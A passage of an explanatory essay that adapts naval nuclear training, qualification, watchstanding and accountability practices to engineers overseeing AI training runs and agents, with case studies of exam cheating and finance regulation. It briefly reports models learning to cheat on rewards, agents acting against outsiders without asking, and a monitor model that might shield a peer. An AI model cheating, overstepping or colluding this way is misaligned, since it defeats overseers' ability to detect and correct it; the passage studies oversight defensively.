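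An AI company could apply a scheme like this to the fairly small group of people who have lasting access to model weights or can approve access for others. Extending it to everyone who edits reward code would mean investigating the private lives of a large part of the staff. For most of them the main danger is an honest mistake, which better training and checking would do more to prevent than investigation would.

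Even for the smaller group, the company would have to decide what it was screening for. A record of reckless driving may be evidence that a person will be careless with a reactor, but it is much weaker evidence that they will sell model weights to a rival, and a foreign agent would try to keep a clean record. Unexplained money, undisclosed outside work and pressure from a foreign government are more relevant to theft. Checks for foreign pressure would fall hardest on engineers with family abroad, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

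Because thieves are rare, a screen would also produce many false alarms. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees would steal weights if they could, and a screen detects 80% of such people while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, fewer than two thieves. Any screen for a rare trait has this problem unless it makes very few errors. A flag would justify a closer look or a temporary limit on access, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

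Harsh rules, such as Rickover's permanent ban on operators caught using drugs, can also discourage people from admitting problems. An engineer who expected to lose their career over debt or depression would have good reason to hide it, and a blackmailer could then use the secret against them. The company could reduce this risk by promising that people who come forward can keep their pay and return to sensitive work once the problem has passed.

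Companies might also mistake loyalty to the employer for trustworthiness. Parnas expects some employers to dislike licensing because licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before profit. If a company ran the screening alone, it could turn away the people most likely to halt an expensive training run or report a danger to the authorities. An outside body could set the criteria and hear appeals, while the company collects most of the evidence.

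## Examining and certifying them

After a year's training, a naval student still needed a certification, the formal record that a person is qualified. Rickover told Congress that certification meant the plant manager was willing to take responsibility for the reactor's safety while that student operated it. Managers at an AI company who certified an engineer to change a training run would accept a similar responsibility, and would want good evidence first.

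### How the Navy tested an operator

In 1979, students at Nuclear Power School took weekly quizzes, a two-hour exam about every ten days, and a four-hour comprehensive exam before they graduated. The school banned multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Students wrote essays and definitions and did calculations, so that instructors could see whether they understood the theory well enough to apply it to a plant. Two instructors prepared each exam, and a third took it as a trial. Four more people then reviewed it, the last of whom was the commanding officer.

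At the prototype, each student carried a "qualification standard", a document listing everything they had to know or do. Each student collected about 1,000 signatures from instructors in it and spent about four hours on each of some 60 plant systems. A typical item required the student to sketch a system from memory. Only authorised instructors could sign, and the prototypes embossed certain signatures to prevent abuse.

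Instructors graded every training watch, and an unsatisfactory one did not count. An officer needed at least ten satisfactory watches as engineering officer of the watch, followed by a final watch that three people graded independently: a Naval Reactors representative, a senior plant manager and the instructor on duty. All three had to give the officer a passing grade. The final written exam lasted four hours for enlisted students and eight for officers, and essays and calculations made up at least 40% of any prototype exam.

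The last test was an oral exam before a board of three members, or four for an officer. The board questioned officers for two or three hours, and a student who got a failing grade from one member in one subject failed the whole exam. Students who failed could try again after more training, before more senior examiners. Over the year, about 12% of officers and 20% of enlisted students failed academically.

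After graduation, officers usually took three to six months to qualify again on their own ship. The commanding officer personally certified every reactor operator. Officers who hoped to run a ship's engineering department later went to Washington for a seven-and-a-half-hour written exam and three oral interviews.

Civil operators took written exams of similar length. According to Denton, the operator's exam covered seven subjects and took six to eight hours, and senior operators spent another four to six hours on five more. Most questions required essay answers. An NRC examiner then gave each applicant an operating test of four to six hours, mostly in the control room. The examiner described the symptoms of an accident, and the applicant explained what to do and mimed the actions at the controls. The naval officer's final watch was a more realistic test because the officer was running a working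 plant.

### Staying qualified

Rickover believed that operators' knowledge declined no matter how often they stood watch, so the Navy made everyone requalify completely every two years. It also had a currency rule, which required a minimum amount of recent practice. An engineering officer of the watch had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month. Officers who fell short came off the list of qualified watchstanders until they completed special training set by the ship's engineer. After more than six months away from a watch station, they had to requalify on it from the beginning.

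Civil operators in 1979 also requalified every two years and took a written exam every year. Anyone who scored below 80% in a category had to attend lectures on it. Anyone who scored below 70% overall had to stop licensed work until they had retrained and scored at least 70% on another exam. An operator who had not done the job for four months had to show the NRC that they still understood the plant.

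Today's federal rule for civil operators, 10 CFR Part 55, is stricter about practice. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, more than double the 24 hours that the Navy required of its officers in 1979. Operators who miss the minimum must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before they resume. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and a comprehensive written examination in each requalification cycle of up to two years. The licence expires after six years.

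The 70% rule would be a poor model for AI. A civil operator could score 72%, attend some lectures and keep working, whatever the wrong answers were about. An AI engineer could score 95% and still not know that the reward code must not have access to the model's reasoning. The naval board's rule would work better, because under it a good average could not make up for one dangerous weakness.

### Cheating at Charleston and on the Memphis

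In February 2014 a sailor at the Navy's Charleston training unit reported that colleagues were cheating on the qualification examination for engineering watch supervisor, the most senior enlisted watch. The cheats were experienced enlisted sailors on the instructing staff. *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (Garamone, 2014) reported a first estimate that about 30 of 150 watchstanders were involved.

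The ring turned out to be larger and had operated for at least seven years. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that someone took a master file of tests and answers from a Navy computer before 2007. Sailors shared these "Pencil Files" by personal email and thumb drive. The files contained all 600 answers to five versions of the examination, and a "Pencil Number" indicated which version each sailor should expect. The unit used the five versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004, although written rules required frequent changes.

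Of the 78 sailors investigators implicated, the Navy was discharging 34 by August 2014 and had suspended the punishment of two more. It had exonerated 32, and ten alleged ringleaders remained under criminal investigation. One officer received a verbal warning for poor oversight of the examinations. Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, adds that seven people who knew about the scheme said they kept quiet for fear of repercussions.

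Admiral John Richardson, then head of Naval Reactors, said there had never been any question that the reactors were being operated safely. If he was right, these experienced sailors probably knew enough to stand watch without honestly passing the written exam, which makes it harder to say what the exam added.

Richardson's predecessor had dealt with a similar case on the submarine Memphis in November 2010. The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* reports that sailors received answers by email before qualification exams, took tests without a proctor and openly asked officers for the answer keys. The submarine lost about 10% of its crew to disciplinary measures. The Navy also removed the commanding officer but did not accuse him of taking part, according to The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010).

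How common this was in the submarine force is uncertain. A Memphis crew member complained that many others had got away with cheating, and the Navy closed the complaint as unsubstantiated. But two months before the Memphis case, the head of Naval Reactors had told the chief of naval operations that he could not say the problem was solved. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Culture Problem Surfaces from the Deep* (2010), a former officer of another submarine, the Hartford, describes needing five attempts to pass a "basic" qualification paper that bore little relation to how the ship worked. The officer writes that senior crew members had secretly falsified the officer's scores to avoid attention from headquarters.

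### Cheating at Malmstrom

Air Force officers at Malmstrom, Montana, who were responsible for launching nuclear missiles, took frequent tests with a pass mark of 90%. CBS News' *Air Force fires 9 commanders in nuke missile cheating scandal* reports that in January 2014 investigators looking into illegal drugs found cheating on these tests. According to PBS NewsHour, four junior officers, whom investigators called the "librarians", had allegedly sent out answers, partly by text message. Lyle's official account, *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*, reports that 79 officers and 10 leaders were punished. None of the leaders had taken part directly, but the Air Force held them responsible for poor oversight.

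Most of the missile officers apparently could have passed without cheating. When the Air Force made nearly the whole missile force retake the test, 95.6% of the 472 officers passed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* describes that rate as in line with past averages, so a commander who tracked only the pass rate would have seen nothing unusual while the cheating was going on.

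The Air Force secretary said the officers regarded even 95% as a failure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*. ExchangeMonitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* explains that promotion was part of the reason and that superiors had pressed their subordinates for perfect marks. Investigators found that the same commanders tacitly condoned rule-bending. The Air Force kept the 90% threshold but began recording only pass or fail, and gave more weight to how crews performed in the field.

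### Why people cheated

The need for near-perfect scores to advance a career explains the cheating at Malmstrom well, but the naval cases only in part. Rickover had described naval qualification as pass or fail, so sailors had less to gain from a perfect mark. The accused at Charleston told Richardson that they had seen little risk of getting caught and that the work was stressful. Former submarine officers complained that the examinations kept getting harder and had little to do with the skills sailors needed. An AI company should keep scores from the people who decide promotions and bonuses, but that would not remove these other causes.

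The local unit also had an interest in good results. On the Hartford, senior crew members falsified scores to protect the ship from scrutiny. An AI company would have a stronger reason to be lenient, because a shortage of qualified engineers might delay a training run. Someone outside the team that needs the engineer should therefore write and grade the exam.

Colleagues at both Charleston and Malmstrom knew about the cheating and said nothing, and neither examination system detected it. It came out at Malmstrom through a drug investigation, and at Charleston through a sailor who had become more afraid of getting caught after the news from Malmstrom. Some critics in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon cheating scandals* blame the testing system more than individual ethics. The stale questions at Charleston support their view, but ethics mattered too, because the rules there were clear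 and the people who broke them were senior enough to be teaching others.

All three groups cheated on tests that had an answer key. A key is much less useful in an oral board, where the examiner can ask follow-up questions, or on a graded watch.

### A qualification card for training runs

The card below illustrates how an AI company might certify the person authorized to start or change a large training run. Its numbers are invented, and its structure is based on the naval qualification standard.

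| Part of the card | What the engineer must do | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-offs | Explain or demonstrate 40 items, such as restoring a run from a checkpoint, or sketching from memory everything that feeds into the reward | An engineer already qualified on that item |
| Supervised runs | Start six small runs alone, then one large run under instruction | The qualified engineer responsible for the large run |
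| Drills | Respond to eight staged faults, including two false alarms and one drill without warning | A drill leader from another team |
| Evaluated shift | Take charge of a live run for one shift, with an instructor present | Three graders, who must all agree |
| Oral board | Answer questions for two hours about the company's own training system | Three members, one from outside the company, any of whom can fail the candidate |
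| Expiry | Requalify after two years, after six months without practice, or after a major change to the training system | The executive who authorises large runs |

The card has 40 sign-offs instead of the Navy's 1,000 because busy colleagues may sign a long list without asking the questions. The company should make a few items essential, so that failing any one of them means failing the card. One would be the sketch of what feeds into the reward, since it tests for the kind of fault that exposed the reasoning of Anthropic's models to the reward code.

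The requirements include small runs because large ones are rare. A naval officer could stand ten supervised watches within a few months, but an engineer who took part in two large runs a year would need five years to start ten.

The same engineer would have trouble staying current after qualifying. Two watches a month is 24 a year, so two real starts would leave the engineer 22 short. Careful scheduling cannot solve the problem. If the pattern repeats every year, the two gaps between starts total twelve months, so at least one lasts six months or more. That is longer than the four months the NRC allowed in 1979, and longer than the Navy's six months unless the starts are exactly half a year apart.

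Time spent monitoring a run could count towards the total, because a large run can last for weeks or months. But an engineer who only monitors gets no practice in the decisions the card covers, such as which checkpoint to go back to or whether to accept a change in the reward code. Most of that practice would have to come from drills and small runs. If each took two hours, 22 of them would take 44 hours a year, or just over one working week.

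In 1979, civil nuclear regulation required each operator to carry out or direct at least ten changes to the reactor's power controls in a two-year licence period. Operators could do these on a simulator if it closely resembled their own plant. An AI company would have to keep updating its drills to meet the same condition, because engineers who rehearsed on last year's training system might learn to look for an alarm that no longer exists.

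The company could also certify fewer people so that each gets more practice. If it starts eight large runs a year, having two engineers share them instead of four would give each engineer four runs instead of two, and the gaps between an engineer's runs could shrink to three months. But the company would struggle if one of the two left or fell ill during a run.

### Written papers when a model can answer them

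AI models can now answer most essay and calculation questions of the kind the Navy set, which undermines two of the Navy's defences against cheating. Changing the questions makes a stolen answer key like the Pencil Files useless, but candidates can still use a model to answer new questions. For the same reason, banning multiple choice no longer protects an exam that candidates take unsupervised, as sailors did on the Memphis. Candidates now need to take written exams in a supervised room with no phones or computers.

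A short closed-book exam, taken without a model, could test what engineers have to know when they can't trust or reach their assistant, including how to stop a run and whom to call. An engineer might have to decide whether to stop a run because the model is behaving suspiciously, and the assistant on their screen could be a copy of the same model. The assistant could also be unavailable because the security team has shut down part of the network.

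In the rest of the examination, candidates could use the models they normally work with. The examiner could plant errors in the model's work and see whether the candidate finds them. For example, the examiner might give the candidate a model's summary of the training logs that leaves out a sign of cheating. As with the replayed incidents in training, some exercises should contain no error. The company could also plant a few errors in normal work, provided that someone removes them before they reach a real run.

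Models could help the examiners as well. The Charleston unit relied on five versions of an exam for about a decade, and good essay questions take time to write. A model can produce a new version for every candidate, leaving a qualified person to check the questions and the marking guide. The company should not let candidates practise with the same question-writing system, or they may see questions very close to those on the real exam.

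The oral board matters more when written answers are easy to obtain. It should meet in person, because a candidate on a video call could read a model's replies from the screen. It also needs a member who does not work with the candidate, since colleagues may find it hard to fail someone they like or whose help they need. The time required is considerable but manageable. A company that examines 200 engineers every two years would hold 100 boards a year. If each board has three members and lasts two hours, they would take 600 hours of examiners' time a year.

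## Standing watch over models and training runs

Once naval operators have qualified, they can be listed on the watch bill, the roster that assigns people to stations. During a watch, which lasts a few hours, each operator runs or supervises one defined part of the plant. An AI company with certified engineers would need a similar roster, because certification does little good if no certified engineer is watching when a run goes wrong.

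### What a naval watch requires

On a submarine, one person sits at the reactor controls, while others look after the electrical plant, the throttles and the machinery spaces, all under the engineering officer of the watch. Nobody leaves a station until a qualified relief has taken it over. The relief reads the logs, inspects the equipment, asks about anything unusual and then says aloud that they have the watch. The previous person remains responsible until then.

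Operators record readings from their equipment at regular intervals so they can see a slow drift before it sets off an alarm. They also hang tags on any valve or switch that nobody may move, usually because somebody is working on the equipment. Students at the prototypes learned watch relief and tagging in seminars of no more than seven, and Rickover told Congress that those who merely listened got no credit.

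He also required strict compliance with written procedures, which the Navy often calls verbatim compliance. Engineers who knew the plant's design wrote the procedures and kept revising them as they learned from other reactors. Instructors asked students to explain the purpose of each step and what would happen if they skipped it. An operator who can explain this is more likely to notice when a step does not fit the state of the plant.

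AI companies could copy the handover more easily than the procedures. They can write exact steps for restoring a checkpoint, revoking an agent's passwords or cutting off a test network, but not for working out why a model has started to behave oddly. A handover log might have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff did not know that another team had seen the agents' message board a month earlier. Each shift would have had to keep the sighting listed as unresolved until somebody explained it, as a tag stays on a valve until the work is done.

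### Departing from a procedure, and stopping

An operator who finds that a procedure is wrong should normally stop, leave the plant in a safe condition and get a correction approved. In an emergency there may be no time to do this. For civil plants, the federal rule 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a departure from the licence conditions if somebody must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action is obviously as protective. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour.

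The Navy evidently expected some deviations from procedure too. According to Denton, commanding officers and prototype managers reported any deviation, along with malfunctions and operating difficulties, directly to Naval Reactors, which then sent the lessons to the rest of the fleet.

An AI company could make it easier to depart from procedure in the safe direction. Anyone on watch could cut an agent's internet access on their own judgement, but restoring it would require the full procedure. But the safe direction isn't always obvious. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database might leave the database unusable, so the people on watch need to know which tasks can stop immediately and which need a few minutes to finish cleanly.

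Civil control-room operators may shut down a reactor without asking permission if they believe safety is at risk. Shutting down a warship's reactor can leave the ship without its main propulsion, so the engineering officer of the watch has to tell the officer in charge of the ship immediately. An AI training run is much easier to stop than either reactor, since stopping it usually leaves computers idle and delays the schedule.

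That cost can still influence the person deciding. Rickover warned against hoping that things will work out despite evidence to the contrary, and thought the temptation was strongest for people who had put time and energy into a project. An engineer on watch may have spent months preparing the run they are watching. A company that wants such an engineer to stop the run when in doubt should require a prompt report and should not penalise a stop that proves unnecessary.

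### Casualty drills

Crews rehearse failures on the real plant as far as safety allows. For each drill, the engineer officer writes a guide explaining how it will start, what it should achieve and who will monitor it. The commanding officer approves the guide and must also approve the drill each time the crew runs it. Before the drill starts, the monitors meet to review the correct response and decide how to present the symptoms of any failure too dangerous to cause. Some drills are unannounced.

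The monitors correct mistakes immediately, because Rickover believed that a badly run drill trains people to do the wrong thing. The drill lasts long enough to test whether the crew can restore the plant, although a second watch section sometimes takes over the recovery. Afterwards the monitors compare notes, and the engineer officer reviews the errors with the watch section once it is off duty.

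An AI company could run a drill in which a harmless script imitates an agent copying data out of a test network. The watch would have to notice the traffic, identify the agent, cut its access, save the logs and call the security team. Drill monitors would need to make sure nobody shut down a real service in response. Restarting the agents deserves as much practice as stopping them, since someone must later decide whether they can safely run again.

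### What AI companies do now

When Meta trained the language model OPT-175B in 2021 and early 2022, engineers took turns on call and kept a logbook, which Meta later released. It is one of the fullest published records of people watching a training run. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. By 2024, software had taken over most of this work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours, but only three incidents needed significant manual intervention.

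People therefore have less to do during a run, but the remaining work is harder. Software can restart a crashed machine, but it may not detect that a model is learning to cheat, so Anthropic runs separate monitors for cheating. Google DeepMind has analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). The company said most of the incidents flagged so far involved agents that had misunderstood their instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively.

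It is less clear who has the authority to stop a run or an agent. OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that the test could continue, so they presumably had the power to halt it, but OpenAI's disclosures do not identify which of them had the final say.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and compared this to an emergency brake (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He wants companies to treat advanced models as insiders who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and to limit what a model can reach using controls that sit outside the model. He also proposes that every meaningful action leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and that no model check its own work.

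His brake is a necessary part of a watch, but OpenAI and AISI both seem to have had one. OpenAI's staff did not know enough to use theirs, and AISI's staff did not use theirs until as much as three days after the behaviour began, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. Naval practice adds a qualified person who is awake at the station, has read the log and is obliged to act.

### How many people one post needs

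Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each, assuming nobody takes a holiday, falls ill or trains. If a quarter of paid time goes on leave and training, each person has 30 hours a week for the watch, and the post needs 168 ÷ 30 = 5.6 people.

Handovers raise the figure to about 5.8, because a 15-minute overlap at each of three daily shift changes adds 5.25 paid hours a week. In practice the company would hire six people. A company that wanted separate watches over its training runs, its internal agents and its safety tests would need 17 or 18 qualified people to keep just one on duty at each post.

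Rickover's prototypes ran around the clock with four crews, so each crew averaged 42 hours a week on shift. Staff and students also worked additional hours after their eight-hour shifts. An AI company that staffed an around-the-clock post with four engineers would be asking for similar hours, and engineers can leave for a competitor more easily than sailors can leave the Navy.

On-call duty is cheaper, because one engineer can carry the phone for a week while doing other work. It suits faults that set off a reliable alarm and can wait half an hour, such as a stalled run, but it is a poor way to handle an escaping agent. The engineer may have to wake up, log in and understand the situation while the agent keeps acting. Spreading the watch across offices in three time zones would let everyone work in daylight with the same headcount, but more sites would need access to sensitive systems.

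### How watches fail

In 2017 two American destroyers collided with merchant ships. The Fitzgerald hit a container ship off Japan on 17 June, killing seven sailors, and the John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore on 21 August, killing ten. Both ships had people on watch at every important station, which shows that a fully staffed watch can still fail. These were bridge watches on conventionally powered ships, outside the control of Naval Reactors.

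In its report of November 2017, the Navy judged both collisions avoidable. On the Fitzgerald, the officer in charge of the bridge neither manoeuvred in time nor called the captain, as Navy procedures required. The team also used its radars poorly, and the ship's leaders had let the preceding schedule tire the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, attributed the collision mainly to the bridge team's failure to act early. It also criticised poor communication between the bridge and the ship's combat information centre, and the Navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue.

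On the McCain, the captain decided to divide steering and engine control between two sailors at separate consoles. In the process, the crew transferred steering to the second console without realising it. The helmsman thought steering had failed, and the ship turned into the tanker's path within minutes. Some of the sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system and had not trained properly on the McCain's. The NTSB blamed the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the bridge watch had averaged about five hours' sleep in the previous day.

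The problem went beyond two crews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that by June 2017, 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. The Navy had rules about who was ready to sail but kept sending the ships out. An AI company rushing to finish a model could likewise ignore its own rules for keeping qualifications current, and put a tired engineer in charge of a training system that had changed since they qualified.

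Even a rested, well-trained person watches badly when little happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in one-second steps and report the occasional double step. They caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and less than 75% in the second. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people a task that resembled baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

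Reliable automation can make this worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers flew a simulator while an automated system managed the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 80% when it varied. The difference disappeared for people whose only task was monitoring the engines, which is a good reason not to give the person on watch other work.

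Alarms can also weaken people's own checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared volunteers who had an automated aid with others who had only the instruments. Volunteers with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it caught 97% of those events. The volunteers were students in a laboratory, so the size of the effect may not carry over to engineers who know their systems. But an AI watch depends heavily on automated monitors, and Anthropic's tests show that such monitors miss some cheating.

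The design of Rickover's plants avoided part of this problem. He preferred simple systems that operators mainly controlled directly, and a reactor stable enough to withstand expected disturbances without immediate action. His operators had regular work to keep them attentive, and usually had time to think. AI training has moved away from direct operator control since Meta's engineers restarted OPT-175B by hand. Shorter shifts at the screen, regular readings that somebody must interpret and write down, and unannounced drills could restore some of that activity.

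Data on people supervising AI agents are newer and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when it matters. But the study could not count the errors that users missed. Anthropic has separately reported that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, which makes it easy to approve a dangerous one by habit.

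### When agents do the work

AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers had to approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Reviewing AI-generated code has become a bottleneck in the industry, according to Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026). Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

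The 88% figure leaves about one change in eight that needed no such help. It is also a poor measure of attention, since it counts a single typed correction the same as an afternoon of debugging. The share may also fall. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

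An agent resembles a naval student on a training watch, in that a qualified person is responsible for what it does. An instructor at the prototype reactor could follow each move as the student made it, but an engineer supervising a dozen agents cannot, and the agents work much faster than a student.

Researchers who study teams of people and robots estimate how many machines one person can manage by dividing the time a machine can work alone by the time each intervention takes, then adding one. If an agent works for 25 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one engineer can keep 25 ÷ 5 + 1 = 6 agents busy, but has no time to look at anything else. With four agents, the engineer would have a third of each half-hour free.

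The formula assumes that a machine that needs help waits for it. The agents at AISI did not ask before acting against outsiders, so a safety watch cannot rely on agents to ask. It has to rely on monitors that raise alarms, and the number of alarms then limits how much it can oversee. If a person takes ten minutes to investigate each alarm, a post staffed around the clock can handle 144 a day, or 72 if half the time goes to logs, drills and looking around. At 72 a day, if a company's agents complete a million tasks daily, the monitor could flag only about one task in 14,000 before the watch fell behind. Tuning the monitor to flag fewer tasks would reduce the workload but miss more real problems.

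Another AI model could sort the alarms first, but that brings back the risk of over-reliance. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that oversight breaks down if a monitor won't report failures because it is protecting a peer. Using a model from a different developer might reduce the danger, although two models trained on similar data could miss the same problems. The watch should also investigate a random sample of the alarms the model dismissed, to see what it is missing.

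Agents can also act faster than the person on watch can respond, so that person should not be the only safeguard. Reactors shut down automatically when a reading crosses a limit, and people then decide whether to restart them. A company could likewise have software pause an agent that tries to reach an outside network or delete a large amount of data, and let only a qualified engineer resume it. False alarms would delay some work, but people tend to tolerate delays better for high-risk agents, such as those with access to model weights or live systems, than for agents fixing a web page. One engineer might reasonably watch a handful of the high-risk agents directly and leave the rest to automatic limits and spot checks.

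## Making one person answerable

An engineer on watch is responsible for a few hours of operating a system that other people designed, trained and decided to run. The naval regime also makes a named person answerable for those earlier decisions, with a single director at the top.

### Rickover's doctrine

Rickover told Congress that splitting a job among several officials leaves nobody responsible for it. He thought the reactor program would fail if one person ran it for the Navy and another for the Atomic Energy Commission, or if research, construction, training and repair each had a different head. He compared such arrangements to a Thomas Nast cartoon in which the Tweed Ring, the corrupt politicians who ran New York around 1870, form a circle and each man points his thumb at his neighbour. His test was whether you could name the one person responsible when something went wrong.

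Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* also reprints a magazine article on management that Rickover wrote in September 1979. In it, Rickover argues that people should feel they own their jobs and will stay in them indefinitely, because someone who treats a job as a stepping stone will neglect its long-term problems. He also wanted an independent source to check his work, and written records that would show years later why someone had made a decision. One person could therefore answer for the work while others checked it, as civil regulators did when they independently reviewed the safety of his ships.

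Part of the doctrine is true by definition, since a committee can't be the one responsible person. But the claim that work becomes safer when one person answers for it needs evidence.

### The director's post in law

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover retired, to preserve the structure he had built. The order puts one person in charge of both the Navy and the Energy Department halves of the programme (Reagan Library, 1982). That person must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The two departments' secretaries appoint the person for eight years, with the president's approval, and can shorten or extend the term only if they both agree.

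The director supervises the laboratories, sets and enforces safety standards, and has a say in who operates the plants. The director reports to the head of the Navy but can also go directly to either secretary, so an admiral who wants a ship back at sea cannot easily keep a safety problem from them. The long term in office gives the director a reason to care about problems that take years to appear.

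Congress gave the order the force of law in 1984. The U.S. Code's current *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) provision keeps it in force "until changed by law", so a president alone cannot revoke it. When Congress reorganised the Energy Department's nuclear work in 1999, it gave the head of the civilian side the "responsibilities, authorities, and accountability" for the office, as the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* states. An AI company that named a safety officer without similar powers would be copying only the accountability.

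The order sets no penalty for a director who fails. Whether the threat of a penalty adds anything is easier to study in banking.

### Senior managers in British finance

In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that senior British bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It argued, much as Rickover had, that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

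The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime works. The PRA supervises banks and insurers, and shares responsibility for the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm draws up a map showing how the managers' duties fit together, and must assign certain duties to somebody, including oversight of whistleblowing and outsourcing.

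Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they run. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator has to show that the manager did not do what someone in that position could reasonably have done. The government first planned to make managers prove they had acted properly, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

For jobs below senior manager level that could cause significant harm, firms certify each year that the staff are "fit and proper". The employer makes this judgement itself, without an examination like the Navy's. Firms must also get references covering a recruit's previous six years, so that someone with a bad record cannot simply move to another bank.

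In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA urged caution because regulated firms were answering their regulator. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms under the regime. A separate survey of bank employees is slightly better evidence. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But that survey had no comparison group and covered more employees over time. Firms also gave the PRA examples of practical changes, such as better handovers between senior staff and clearer duties for the board.

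### Few cases, and one large failure

Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. From March 2016 to September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). It fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Between 2022 and part of 2024, the FCA closed 32 cases against senior managers and took action in only two cases, according to figures from the law firm HSF Kramer (2024).

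Across about 7,850 senior posts, firms told the PRA of disciplinary action against senior managers 16 times in about four and a half years, a number the PRA called modest. The low number could mean that the regime deters misconduct well or that firms avoid reporting it, and the figures don't show which.

The case closest to AI engineering involved TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data moved successfully, but the platform immediately failed, affecting all of TSB's branches and many of its 5.2 million customers. Service did not return to normal until December. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. The law firm Linklaters noted that this was the first penalty for breaking the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers.

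Abarca had assured TSB's board that the bank's main supplier was ready for the move. The PRA found that he had not ensured TSB had enough evidence of this, had not kept reassessing the supplier's capacity, and had not properly considered whether to investigate further before giving the assurance. A manager could make the same mistake by telling an AI company's board that a test network is secure because the team that built it said so.

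The PRA fined Abarca for steps he had failed to take, but only five years later, after he had left the post. Regulators also held the bank responsible, fining it £48.65 million, about 600 times Abarca's fine.

### What Britain is now cutting

In July 2025 the UK government proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out its decisions. The government intends to remove the certification of less senior staff from statute and let regulators design a lighter replacement. For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. According to HSF Kramer, a bill containing these changes had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The FCA (2026) announced that the regulators have already changed their rules to reduce the number of certified roles by around 15%.

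Firms with many certified staff complained of thousands of assessments every year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A minority said it supported accountability below the top level. The government kept the principle that named senior managers must answer for their areas. An AI regime that asked employers to vouch for thousands of engineers every year could well draw the same complaints. The British experience is weaker evidence about naval qualification, because the certificate never required anyone to demonstrate a skill.

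### Two security chiefs in court

American authorities have taken legal action against two heads of computer security as individuals. In November 2016, hackers who had copied data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers demanded money from the company. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security at the time, and Sullivan did not tell the agency about the breach.

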